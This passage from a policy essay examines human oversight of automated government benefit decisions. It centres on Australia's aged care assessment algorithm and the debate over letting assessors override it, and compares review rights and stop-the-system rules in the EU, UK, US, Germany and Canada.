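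The problem was especially clear for people with motor neurone disease, which can disable a person within months. In early June 2026, after complaints that the tool underrated the urgency of these cases, aged care minister Sam Rae announced a temporary priority pathway for people with the disease. With an override, assessors could have moved these patients up one by one from the first day, and the department would have seen from their reasons that it had a wider problem. Instead, ministers had to change the Rules, and the remedy came seven months later. Officials had been unable to tell the Senate hearing how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's outcome.

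In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), the presenter repeatedly asked Rae whether a person could override the tool. Rae answered that the rules had to be the same for everyone, and that people could ask for a review after the decision.

Requests for review rose to 989 between November 2025 and June 2026, from 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the previous assessment framework, according to HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026). Rae estimated that this was still only about half of one percent of assessments. By early June the department had finalised 606 of the requests, according to Liao in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. It had changed 132 decisions and affirmed 92, while people had withdrawn 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing.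 These figures leave 65 of the finalised requests unexplained.

The department changed 22 percent of the decisions in the reviews it finished. Critics can instead cite 59 percent, which counts only the decisions it either changed or affirmed. At the time of the Senate hearing, it had changed 24 of 181, or 13 percent, so the later reviews were more favourable to claimants. None of these percentages measures how often the tool is wrong, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a bad result, and many people with bad results never ask.

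One critic told Aged Care Insite that, until recently, people had to ask by writing to a single office in South Australia within 28 days, and advocates weren't allowed to write for them. He said many people missed the deadline because they didn't know about it, and others were reluctant to complain even when they weren't getting the help they needed.

Review may also be a weaker remedy than it looks, because if the Rules bind delegates to the algorithm's result, they presumably bind reviewers too. A reviewer could then correct a wrong answer in the questionnaire but could not reject a bad result that followed from correct answers, as in Marjorie's case, where the form was accurate on the day her assessor filled it in.

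### The bill and the Ombudsman's report

In June 2026 the opposition Coalition introduced a bill to restore the override. It would let qualified assessors depart from the tool's result, and it would require decision notices to explain how the assessor used the tool and what part professional judgement played. Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who thought the result was wrong would have a right to a new assessment. This right matters because an override applies only to current cases, and by June the tool had been classifying people for seven months.

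Accounts of the bill differ on how far the override would go. HelloCare describes a power to change any inaccurate result, while Aged Care Insite describes a power to act when the tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority. Suppose the tool places 100 people one level too low and another 100 one level too high. If assessors correct all 200 results, total funding stays about the same. If they can only move people up, total funding rises because the first 100 move up a level and the other 100 stay too high. Even if assessors can do both, those who meet people in their homes may be more willing to raise funding than to cut it.

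The Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026 with the support of the Coalition, the Greens and Pocock, its co-sponsors (Australian Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). As a concession, Rae offered that morning to let assessment organisations refer a case to the System Governor, the Act's title for the head of the department, if they thought the tool had failed to reflect a person's needs. The bill then stalled in the House of Representatives, where the governing Labor party has a majority and moved to shut down debate. Labor senator Anita Green argued that such a broad discretion could make the system less fair and slow down access to care.

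The Commonwealth Ombudsman had meanwhile begun an investigation. Two members of the Australian Human Rights Commission welcomed it in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), calling human oversight and accessible review essential. The Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He was concerned that assessors couldn't change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and that the public couldn't find out how answers led to results. He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. One called for plain-language explanations, a route to review and published algorithms, and the other for a body to monitor and audit automated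 decisions.

The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, the official who wrote the email of 19 October had told colleagues that the algorithm was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be true, because a fixed formula is easy to check for someone who has it, but outsiders didn't have it. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, three weeks before the Ombudsman's report, but he wasn't yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

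The Ombudsman recommended a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Whether a result is clinically inappropriate is a professional opinion about needs, which another clinician can check. The best-interests test is much looser, because more help is in almost any older person's interests. The Ombudsman would give the power to the delegate, while the bill would give it to assessors. Under the Ombudsman's proposal, Marjorie's assessor would have to persuade a colleague who had never met her. That would be slower, but a second opinion might reduce the differences between assessors that worry the government.

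The department only noted this recommendation and pointed to its narrower referral route, which it expects to open in January 2027. The government has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, with a report due in the first half of 2027.

The Ombudsman didn't test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or estimate how many people received a wrong one. The department cited its 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25, but the Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

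The case for an override holds even if the tool is rarely wrong. Assessors completed more than 130,000 assessments in the March quarter of 2026, so a tool that was right 99 percent of the time would still have produced about 1,300 wrong results in those three months. Overrides may be enough if errors are rare, but if the tool regularly gives wrong results for people with dementia, for instance, the government needs to fix it, because otherwise a person's care would depend on whether their assessor was willing to challenge the result.

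In November, a Senate committee went further than the Ombudsman by calling for immediate changes to the law so that assessors could override the tool. The committee's interim report found that flawed scoring was delaying care and pushing people into hospitals and residential homes too early, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). Yesil, a doctor who works on AI in health care, points out that allowing overrides would not repair the scoring.

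### When staff will not check the result

An override is useless if officials assume the computer must be right. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes how officials made this assumption in the case of a man he calls Mr D. The case concerned a visa rather than a benefit, but it still left a family without an income.

Mr D was living in Australia on a bridging visa, which let him stay and work while the Department of Home Affairs considered his application for protection. The department refused it, and he appealed. One division of the tribunal ruled in his favour and sent the application back to the department for reconsideration. Three months later, another division, handling his wife's case, noted that it had no jurisdiction over his case because the first division had already decided it.

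The department's records showed that the second division lacked jurisdiction, but not why. The computer system therefore processed his case as if he had never made a proper appeal, and automatically cancelled his visa in October 2023. The cancellation was unlawful, and it led his employer to suspend him.

His lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision, which should have settled the matter, but the department told him to apply for a new visa. It rejected his first application, wrongly claiming that he had no valid protection application under way. It rejected the second because nobody had revoked the cancellation, but that was only because the department hadn't checked whether the cancellation was lawful. When he complained, the department replied that it could not review a decision it had already made, and told him to stop sending new complaints about it. By the time it granted his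 third application, the family had been without its only income for more than two months.

The Ombudsman concluded that the department had all the information it needed and should have revoked the cancellation. Unlike the aged care assessors, its staff already had the power to correct the error, but nobody opened the file and compared the tribunal's decision with the computer record, even after a lawyer had sent them the decision. The department agreed to all six of the Ombudsman's recommendations, including an apology, help with applying for compensation, and a review of why the correction had taken so long.

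An agency that wants staff to use an override therefore has to require them to look at the evidence when someone raises a serious doubt. It also has to give them enough time to do so, and not treat every override as a sign of poor performance. Staff who do check may still miss mistakes, and researchers have tested how well human reviewers perform.

### Legal rights to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, as refusing them a benefit does. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented to it, or EU or national law authorises it. Under the first two exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest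 the decision.

Benefit agencies usually rely on the third exception, for which Article 22 is less specific. The law authorising the decision must include "suitable measures" to protect people's rights and interests. The regulation's preamble lists human intervention among the safeguards it expects, but a preamble isn't binding in the way an article is, so a claimant's protection depends heavily on the national law.

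An agency can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". Europe's data protection authorities explained in guidelines finalised in 2018 that a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a benefit agency's fraud score might count as a decision if officials nearly always follow it.

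Australia's aged care tool would probably fail this test if EU law applied there. Assessors spend hours on the answers and delegates check them, but neither group has the authority to change the funding level. The staff who dealt with Mr D seem to have had the authority but didn't consider the relevant data.

Britain has replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, so they could tighten or loosen the test without a new act.

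The old British rule, like the EU's, prohibited significant decisions made solely by automated means, with some exceptions. The new rules permit most of these decisions but attach conditions. Article 22C requires an organisation to tell people about such decisions, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they want it, and let them contest the result. These safeguards also cover decisions that the law authorises, so in this respect British benefit claimants have a clearer right than the GDPR itself gives people in the EU. Article 22B is stricter about sensitive data, including health data, which an agency can generally use for a solely automated decision only with the person's explicit consent or with both a legal basis and a substantial public interest. An automated tool for assessing disability or care needs would have to meet this standard.

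These rights mostly help people after a decision, and only if they ask. They don't give the human who intervenes any extra power over the benefit. If a statute fixes a payment by formula, the reviewer can correct the facts but still has to apply the formula. If a country adopted the British articles word for word and kept Australia's Aged Care Rules, Marjorie would have the right to speak to an official who might have no lawful way to help her.

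New York tried to put the duty directly on agencies. Its Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government (LOADinG) Act became law in December 2024. In its original form, the act barred state agencies from using automated systems to deliver public benefits without continuing, meaningful human review. Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits, be trained to use it, and have the authority to approve, deny or modify its decisions. This came close to giving staff a statutory power to override decisions in individual cases, and claimants wouldn't have had to ask for a review.

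Legislators amended the act in early 2025, and the revised version appears to have dropped the general requirement for human review of benefit decisions. It concentrates on an inventory of the state's AI systems and on disclosing software that agencies use for employment decisions. A New Yorker whose benefits a program has wrongly cut would probably do better to rely on an older protection, the right to a hearing.

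## The view that results should be uniform and corrected on review

People who oppose letting staff override any result they disagree with mostly accept that the program will sometimes be wrong. They object that these overrides create a different kind of unfairness, because two people with the same needs can get different amounts of help.

Suppose Alan, who lives in another city, is Marjorie's age and also depends on a relative who is about to move away. Marjorie's assessor overrides the tool and raises her funding by a level. Alan's assessor accepts the tool's result, perhaps because she is new to the job or because her employer discourages overrides. Alan gets less help than Marjorie for reasons that have nothing to do with his needs, and he will probably never find out.

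Such differences could easily become regional. The ANAO reports that the government has awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts to the organisations that assess older people, and those organisations may train and supervise their staff differently. Overrides may also favour people with confident relatives. An assessor is under more pressure after two hours with an insistent son than after visiting a woman who lives alone and doesn't like to complain.

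The argument for uniform results also rests on limited funds. Suppose a fund of A$100 million supports 5,000 people at A$20,000 each. If assessors raise a fifth of recipients to A$25,000 and the fund doesn't grow, it will cover only about 4,760 people, and the other 240 or so will have to wait. The trade-off is more direct when assessors decide priority, since moving one person up a queue moves others back. Assessors meet the person asking for help, but usually not the people who will wait longer as a result.

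Finally, holders of this view think a wrong rule should be fixed for everyone. If the tool underrates motor neurone disease, overrides help only the patients whose assessors notice and are willing to act. The priority pathway for the disease came late, but it also helps patients whose assessors would have accepted the tool's result.

The principle of treating like cases alike also requires treating different cases differently, and the argument for uniform results is weaker on this point. Marjorie and a neighbour whose daughter is staying could give identical answers on the form. Because the form has no question that separates them, the tool would place them at the same level, which is uniform but unfair to Marjorie.

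### How much officials differ

Some of the best evidence for distrusting discretion comes from American disability insurance, where officials decide whether someone is too ill to work. In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013) used the fact that some examiners approve far more claims than others. They estimated that for about 23 percent of applicants, the examiner they happened to get could determine whether they received benefits.

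But reviewers also decide similar cases differently. In 2017 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied the judges who hear appeals from people refused this benefit. After allowing for other factors, it estimated that the approval rate for a typical claim could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge. An agency that forbids overrides and relies on appeals therefore still has the problem of discretion, and only people who appeal can benefit from that discretion.

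The American figures probably overstate how much more Australian assessors would differ if they could override the tool. American examiners decide each claim for themselves, whereas an Australian assessor would start from the tool's result and usually keep it. Suppose one assessor overrides 2 percent of results and a colleague overrides 12 percent. If they fill in the questionnaire the same way, at least 86 percent of people would get the same level from either of them.

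They may not fill it in the same way, however. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that experts can disagree even when they use well-designed tools. The aged care tool combines 11 clinical tests, each with its own error rate, which compounds the errors. Suppose a higher level of funding starts at 60 points, and one assessor scores a woman at 59 when another would have scored her at 61. The algorithm applies the same rule to both scores, but her funding still depends on which assessor visited her.

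The government could measure this by having two assessors independently assess the same few hundred people, then comparing their results with and without an override. If overrides widened the gap between assessors without bringing funding closer to what a clinical panel thought people needed, that would be good evidence for keeping the ban.

### The health department's defence

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing argues that its Integrated Assessment Tool allocates limited money consistently and is based on a large amount of data. Its *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) describe a three-month pilot that began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments, mainly to gather enough data to refine the classification system. The department also cites more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which, EconoTimes reports, informed later changes to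 the algorithm.

Samples this large can show how older people's answers vary and which problems tend to occur together. They are less useful for showing that a given set of answers leads to the right level of funding. To show that, the department would need to know how people at each funding level managed at home. Open Forum says there are no studies of how well integrated assessments predict the services people go on to use or what happens to them.

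The pilot also probably contains less evidence about dementia than its total suggests. The consultants Taylor Fry found that assessors made very little use of the tests of memory and thinking in its first half. The department noticed and told assessors partway through how important these tests were.

The Ombudsman replied that the trials predated the current tool and legislation. The 2024–25 assessments must also predate them, because that financial year ended four months before the new Act took effect. According to Liao, a Senate hearing was told that the algorithm had never been trialled before its rollout. This is consistent with the department's figures if the 2023 pilot tested the questions and collected data but nobody tested the finished algorithm as a replacement for human judgement. The department is now much better placed to run such a test, because assessors complete more than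 100,000 assessments a quarter under the current law.

The department's other defence is that a poor result can come from poor input. In The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, a spokesperson said that the algorithm relies on assessors to document their advice first, and that assessors still use clinical judgement when they complete the questions. When the department prepared for questions about First Nations people, it similarly focused on the input. Assessors would not be able to override results for this group, but could choose culturally appropriate tests when collecting the information.

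Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, answered that an assessor's input can be right and the output still entirely wrong. Both sides could be describing real cases. An assessor who skips a memory test may cause a result that is too low, while Marjorie's assessor answered every question correctly. The department could show which problem is more common by publishing, for each result it changes, whether the reviewer corrected an answer or rejected the level that correct answers produced.

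The government has also argued that overrides would be expensive. Aged care minister Sam Rae said the opposition's override bill would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and extend waits by around five months. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, describes these claims as unsubstantiated. They are also hard to reconcile with Rae's statement that the tool fails to capture the needs of only a small number of people, because correcting a small number of results should be fairly cheap. Overrides would cost billions only if assessors used them very often, which would mean either that the assessors were far too generous or that the tool was giving many people too little.

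### What the department offers in place of an override

It isn't entirely clear who makes the original decision. In October 2025, department officials said assessment delegates decide a person's classification, using the algorithm. But the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administrative actions* (2025), published that December, says that classification decisions for ongoing home support are automated and that delegates make only other kinds of classification decisions. Senior officials made the arrangements for this automation on behalf of the System Governor, the head of the department, and made similar arrangements for decisions about priority and the allocation of places.

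People can still intervene at several points, the earliest of which is before the decision is final. Until mid-2026, the software locked an assessment once the assessor had completed it, even if someone then found a mistake. Since 29 June, The Medical Republic reports, a delegate who notices an error or omission has been able to send the assessment back. The assessor amends the answers, the algorithm runs again, and the delegate sees the old and new results side by side. Only a clinical delegate can do this for the higher levels of home support, because non-clinical delegates may approve only entry-level help, equipment and home modifications under the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026).

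This is a sensible way to fix a missed test or a wrong answer, but the algorithm still sets the level. Marjorie's assessor could honestly use it if the daughter moved out while the delegate was still considering the case, because the answers would have changed, but not a week before the move. Kathy Eagar, a professor who has criticised the tool, called the new function "a potential workaround that creates extra inefficiencies". It gives assessors who think a result is wrong a reason to look for an answer to change. The record of both results makes this easier to detect, but doesn't show whether the assessor was correcting a fact or trying to reach a particular level.

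After the decision, a delegate who finds an error has 42 days to request a correction. The older person, or a supporter registered to act for them, has 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department to reconsider. It is odd that officials have more time to correct their own mistakes than older people have to find them.

The department proposes to handle cases like Marjorie's through the escalation route for exceptional circumstances, which the government expects to open in January 2027. Egan says a delegate who thinks the tool has failed to capture someone's needs will refer the case to the System Governor, who can then use their own discretion. The head of the department will probably delegate much of this work to other officials, as happened with the arrangements for automating the decisions.

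This route is also a kind of override, but the department will hold the power centrally rather than giving it to the assessor. That should make its use more consistent, because a small team can compare cases and keep to a common standard. The team could easily become a bottleneck, though. If one percent of the assessments in the March quarter of 2026 had needed escalation, it would have had to decide about 20 cases every working day. The older person also depends on someone else to make the referral. Craig Gear, who runs the Older Persons Advocacy Network, welcomed the plan but said the ways to appeal needed to be clarified and independent advocates should be part of the process. He also wanted it to take account of how people's circumstances change after an assessment.

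None of these steps changes the algorithm for everyone. The independent review due in the first half of 2027 is meant to do that, but the reviewers can only recommend changes, and the government will decide whether to change the Rules. If the report arrives in June, people will have been living with the tool's results for about 20 months. That delay is a serious problem for the argument that a faulty rule should be fixed for everyone, because the people the rule harms need help in the meantime.

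### Automating judgement in the disability scheme

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with disabilities. On 14 May 2026, the government introduced a bill to change the scheme, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026). The bill takes uniformity further than the aged care tool, which applies criteria that the government has mostly written into the Rules. The bill lets computers take "evaluative administrative actions", which include decisions where the law calls for judgement.

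As quoted in Feedbagel's *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary government decisions*, the bill covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. Benefit laws often require a state of mind, such as an official being "satisfied" that a person needs a service. A program can't be satisfied in the ordinary sense, so the law has to treat its output as a state of mind.

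The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing gives a milder description in *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, a summary for users of Australian sign language. The summary says the scheme's agency would use computers for some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments. An amendment requires the agency's chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days in advance. This gives outsiders notice of a new system, but a week is too short to test it or bring a legal challenge.

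The government moved more amendments in the Senate on 18 August, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). Parliament had passed the bill by 24 August, when Weisenberger's *Robodebt encore* (2026) reported that dozens of politicians had missed the vote. In September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill with the opposite aim. It would prevent federal agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The bill was still before parliament at that point.

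Critics of the NDIS changes are especially worried about review. In a submission to the Senate's inquiry, the Human Technology Institute (2026), a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, warned of "hidden limitations on internal and external review". Guardian Australia reported in December 2025 that the tribunal would be able to send people for another needs assessment, but not change their plans itself, under the scheme's new way of setting budgets.

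Suppose the program gives Daniel a budget for 20 hours of support a week, and a reviewer is convinced that he needs 30. The reviewer can only order another assessment. That might get him more hours if the first assessment missed something. But if it described Daniel accurately, the new assessor will give much the same answers and a fixed-rule program will produce the same 20 hours, so Daniel will win his review without getting any more support. This view of automated decisions only works if someone at the end of the process can award the 30 hours.

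### Germany's rule for cases that need an official

German law handles the same problem by limiting which cases an agency may fully automate. Since 2017, Section 31a of Social Code Book X, which covers procedure for social benefits, has let an agency issue a fully automated decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The agency must also consider relevant facts a person provides, even if the automatic process would have missed them.

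A German benefit office might recalculate housing support each year. Most tenants report a new rent, the program applies the formula, and no official needs to look at the case. If one tenant adds a note that her son has moved back in because he is ill, the agency can't ignore it just because the program has no field for it, so it will normally have to pass the case to an official. In Australia, a similar note about Marjorie has no effect on her funding.

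Section 31a doesn't expressly forbid automating discretion, unlike Germany's general law on administrative procedure, which allows full automation only where the authority has neither discretion nor room for judgement. But if a benefit decision depends on weighing someone's circumstances, that would usually seem to be a reason for an official to handle it. A program that took the NDIS's evaluative administrative actions would be hard to fit under the German rule.

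Section 31a keeps much of what supporters of uniformity want, because most people with ordinary claims get the same treatment quickly, but the agency has to recognise the unusual cases. German tax law, which has a similar rule, partly addresses this by treating an entry in a designated free-text field as a reason for an official to step in. This helps only people who know which fact matters and write it down. Like the EU and British rights to human intervention, section 31a also gives the official no extra power over the amount.

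### What review has to achieve

An agency that forbids overrides relies on review to correct bad results, so reviews must be quick enough to prevent harm, and how quick that is depends on the case. Aged Care Insite reports that in June 2026 people with standard priority for home support were waiting seven to eight months for funding. A two-month review could correct such a person's level before the funding started, as long as they kept their place in the queue. But people in the urgent category received funding within a month, and someone wrongly left out of that category might deteriorate badly before a reviewer looked at their case. Of the 989 review requests made by June, the department had yet to finalise 383.

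Review also works only if the people harmed ask for it. Rae estimated that those 989 requests were about half of one percent of assessments, which implies roughly 200,000 assessments. If just 2 percent of the results were wrong, 4,000 people would be affected, and three-quarters of the errors would remain even if everyone who asked for a review had a wrong result and won. More than half of the requests that the department finalised ended because the person withdrew or had no legal standing. The department could rely less on complaints by reviewing a random sample of results itself. This would also let it estimate the error rate, which nobody currently knows.

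Reviewers also need the power to change the result when the answers are right but the level is wrong. The department changed 132 decisions, so review does help some people, but it can't help everyone whose result is wrong if the Rules bind reviewers to the algorithm. The route planned for January 2027 could solve this if the System Governor is free to depart from the Rules and does so in more than a handful of cases. Until then, the department is asking people like Marjorie to accept a uniform result without giving them a reliable way to correct it.

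## The view that a named senior official should be able to stop the system

A single faulty rule can harm thousands of people, but overrides and reviews correct only one person's result at a time. Some people therefore want a named senior official to have the power to switch the rule off for everyone.

Suppose the program that counted Noreen's employer twice makes the same mistake for 3,000 of an agency's 300,000 claimants. If one in ten of them complains, the agency's 600 caseworkers receive 300 complaints. Most caseworkers see one or none, and each complaint looks like a slip in one person's employment record. Even if the caseworkers correct all 300 cases, the 2,700 people who didn't complain keep losing a total of $540,000 a fortnight. An official who sees the complaints together can spot the pattern and, if they have authority over the program, stop the losses that afternoon.

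The official needs to be senior because pausing a system has consequences that a caseworker doesn't have the authority to accept. Someone has to move staff to manual decisions, explain the delays to the minister and accept that some people will receive money they aren't entitled to. The head of Australia's employment department took on consequences like these when she paused some payment cancellations under the job-seeker penalty system.

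Naming one person also makes it harder to pass the blame. In the Dutch childcare scandal, officials could blame the law and politicians could blame officials. An official who has signed for a system can't easily claim that stopping it was someone else's job, and so has a reason to ask difficult questions before it starts.

An agency can name an official who has no power to stop the system, or give someone that power without a duty to use it. The rules in the United States, the European Union, Canada and Finland differ considerably on who is named, who can stop the system and who has a duty to do so.

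### The American duty to discontinue

The main American rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), usually called M-25-21. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes AI is high-impact if it decides claims for critical federal benefits, checks whether people still qualify, detects fraud or imposes penalties.

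OMB's definition of AI leaves out systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", so Robodebt's averaging would have been exempt. The memo also binds only federal agencies. American states run unemployment insurance, so the memo probably wouldn't have applied to MiDAS even if MiDAS had relied on a learned model.

Under OMB memo M-25-21, every agency head must appoint a Chief AI Officer with significant expertise in AI to oversee the agency's compliance. A different official can sign to accept the risk of a particular high-impact use. OMB wants agencies to delegate that decision to trained officials at the "lowest appropriate level", and encourages them to choose people who are accountable for the program's results. The memo makes the agency as a whole responsible for stopping a system, and doesn't expressly give either official the power to order a stop.

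An agency must safely discontinue any high-impact use of AI that doesn't follow OMB's minimum practices. The practices require the agency to test the AI before launch, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. The agency must also offer timely human review with a chance to appeal, where appropriate, and let the public give feedback. Where practicable, the AI must have a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm.

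Agencies also need a plan to stop using high-impact AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", but OMB doesn't define that level by an error rate or any other measure. An agency could complete every assessment and keep running a tool that wrongly cuts off one claimant in 20.

The Chief AI Officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system. The officer must first find in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them and the agency meets some other conditions.

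An agency can also avoid the minimum practices by determining that a use on OMB's list isn't high-impact. The Chief AI Officer can reverse this determination. As far as the law allows, the agency must publish a summary of each waiver and determination, with its justification, along with a yearly inventory of its AI.

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which the Biden administration issued in March 2024. The Federation of American Scientists describes the earlier memo as a government-wide framework of risk assessments, safeguards and waivers. M-25-21 kept much of that framework, as well as the role of Chief AI Officer. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* reports that at least 57 agencies had appointed a Chief AI Officer by July 2024.

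M-24-10 required agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a refused benefit, but the new minimum practices omit this useful safeguard. People who don't know that AI was involved are less likely to report the kind of problem that should lead to a pause.

### What agencies did at the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices or stop using the AI. FedScoop, which covers technology in the American government, asked 28 agencies what they had done. According to its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Labor had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the minimum practices. The department listed only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and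 took four others out of service by retiring them or moving them back to an earlier stage.

The deadline led agencies to switch some things off, although FedScoop doesn't identify any of them as a system that decides benefits. FedScoop also found that agencies' statements didn't always match their inventories. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but the inventory showed NASA was still developing its monitoring and had not completed the independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency had one deployed high-impact use that didn't yet meet all the requirements. Under M-25-21, the agency should have stopped that use or obtained a waiver.

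Some agencies instead reclassified their tools as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records management tool, and the Department of Energy did it for two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at one of its laboratories. These decisions may well be right, since a general office assistant rarely determines what anyone is entitled to. But agencies have a strong incentive to reclassify a tool because it is much easier than testing it.

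Other parts of the government are encouraging narrow readings of the high-impact category. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) describes advice from the federal personnel office that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact. A benefits agency could similarly argue that a fraud score only supports the official who makes the decision. M-25-21 limits this argument, because a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. The agency would still have to show that the score wasn't a principal basis for the decision.

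The Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. It had waived the independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it didn't class the tool as high-impact.

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had posted no updated inventories and didn't respond to FedScoop. Health and Human Services oversees Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, so its missing inventory matters to people who depend on benefits. Homeland Security had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, was not sympathetic to the delays because agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

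### Europe's stop button

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Tools that do only narrow or preparatory tasks can be exempt from this category unless they profile people. Like M-25-21, the Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it wouldn't have covered Robodebt's averaging.

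Article 14 requires suppliers to build high-risk systems so that a human overseer can disregard, override or reverse the output. The overseer must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure. An industrial robot is usually safe when it stands still, but the safe state for a benefit system depends on whether the software cuts payments or approves new claims.

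Article 26 requires the agency that uses the system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These people don't have to be senior, and the agency doesn't have to publish their names. DLA Piper, a law firm, suggests that high-stakes decisions may need to go to senior management, but Article 26 doesn't require this.

The Act has a better trigger for stopping a system than M-25-21. If an agency has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the national regulator without undue delay. This applies even if there is no proof of harm and the agency's documents are complete. But the trigger is vague: a fraud score biased against foreigners clearly threatens fundamental rights, while an error that costs everyone €10 a month might not.

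An agency's own officials can't waive these duties. In exceptional cases, such as a threat to public security or people's lives, a national regulator can allow a system into use before it has passed the usual checks. Public authorities must also register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database, with a summary of their assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe the human oversight and what the agency will do if the risks materialise.

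These duties do not yet apply to benefit systems. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. As first passed, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their older systems comply. There is therefore no record of whether agencies suspend systems when they should.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, has published a checklist on human intervention in automated decisions (EDPS, 2026). The checklist recommends more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high.

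### Canada's graded approvals

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has applied to federal departments since 2019. It defines automated decision systems to include rules-based software as well as machine learning, so it would have covered a Canadian equivalent of Robodebt. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision.

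The person responsible is normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program, a senior public servant who reports to the head of the department. Before launch, the department must publish an assessment of the system's likely impact. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and the percentage score places the system at one of four levels. Level I runs up to 25 percent, level II to 50, level III to 75 and level IV to 100. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards. If the department scores at least 80 percent on these, the tool deducts 15 percent from the risk score.

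A system that scores 90 points for risk has 53 percent of the maximum, which puts it at level III. If the department also scores 62 on safeguards, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45 percent, and the system drops to level II.

Under the 2023 version of the directive, software could decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human had to make the final decision at levels III and IV. The head of the department had to approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, had to approve a level IV system. A department whose answers about safeguards brought a system down to level II could therefore avoid both the human decision and the senior approval. Under the tool's instructions, departments also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, so a team that hasn't investigated a risk may get a lower level than a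 team that has.

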